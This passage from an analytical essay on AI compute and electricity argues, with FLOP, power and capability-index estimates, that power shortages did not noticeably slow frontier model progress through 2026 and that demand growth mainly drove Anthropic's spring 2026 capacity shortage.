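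Power at a single site does not explain the gap. If training compute had grown fourfold a year since GPT-4, the largest run in December 2026 would take about 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP. Completing it in 100 days at 30% utilization would require the equivalent of 700,000 H100s. New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene each have more than that. A lab could have used most of one of these sites for such a run, but it presumably valued the chips more for running experiments and serving customers.

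### Releases and capabilities

If a power shortage were hurting training, we would expect smaller runs, among other signs. OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a sixth as much as GPT-4.5 six months earlier. But GPT-5 needed only about 13 MW, by the method used for the 21 MW example, and OpenAI had 1.9 GW by the end of that year. GPT-5 was also the better model, scoring 150 to GPT-4.5's 137 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

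Progress also did not slow as complaints about power grew. The best score on the index rose almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. The acceleration began around April 2024, the month Zuckerberg warned about energy. In the four weeks after Nadella's interview, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress then sped up again in the year from October 2025.

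This is strong evidence against a large delay, but it can't rule out a small one. Epoch AI associates the acceleration with reinforcement learning and with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. New methods like these could have hidden the effect of a shortage. Suppose a lab had lost 20% of its experiment compute for six months because chips sat idle. By Greenblatt's formula, its progress would have slowed by about 6%, putting it 11 days behind. Nobody could detect a delay that short from release dates, since a lab may hold a model back for weeks to finish safety tests or respond to a competitor.

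The effects on customers were easier to see. Tech Brew reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's stricter limits and frequent outages were driving some business customers to competitors. New models kept coming out, as we would expect if electricity limits mainly constrain deployment.

But growth in demand was probably a bigger cause of the shortage than power was. Anthropic had the sharpest shortage of any lab in the spring of 2026, even though it was using New Carlisle, which had more power than any other AI data center at the time. Its revenue rose fivefold in about five months, and neither a utility nor a chip factory could have kept up with that. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1 in May, it got chips and electricity together, so the relief its customers felt doesn't show which of the two had been missing.
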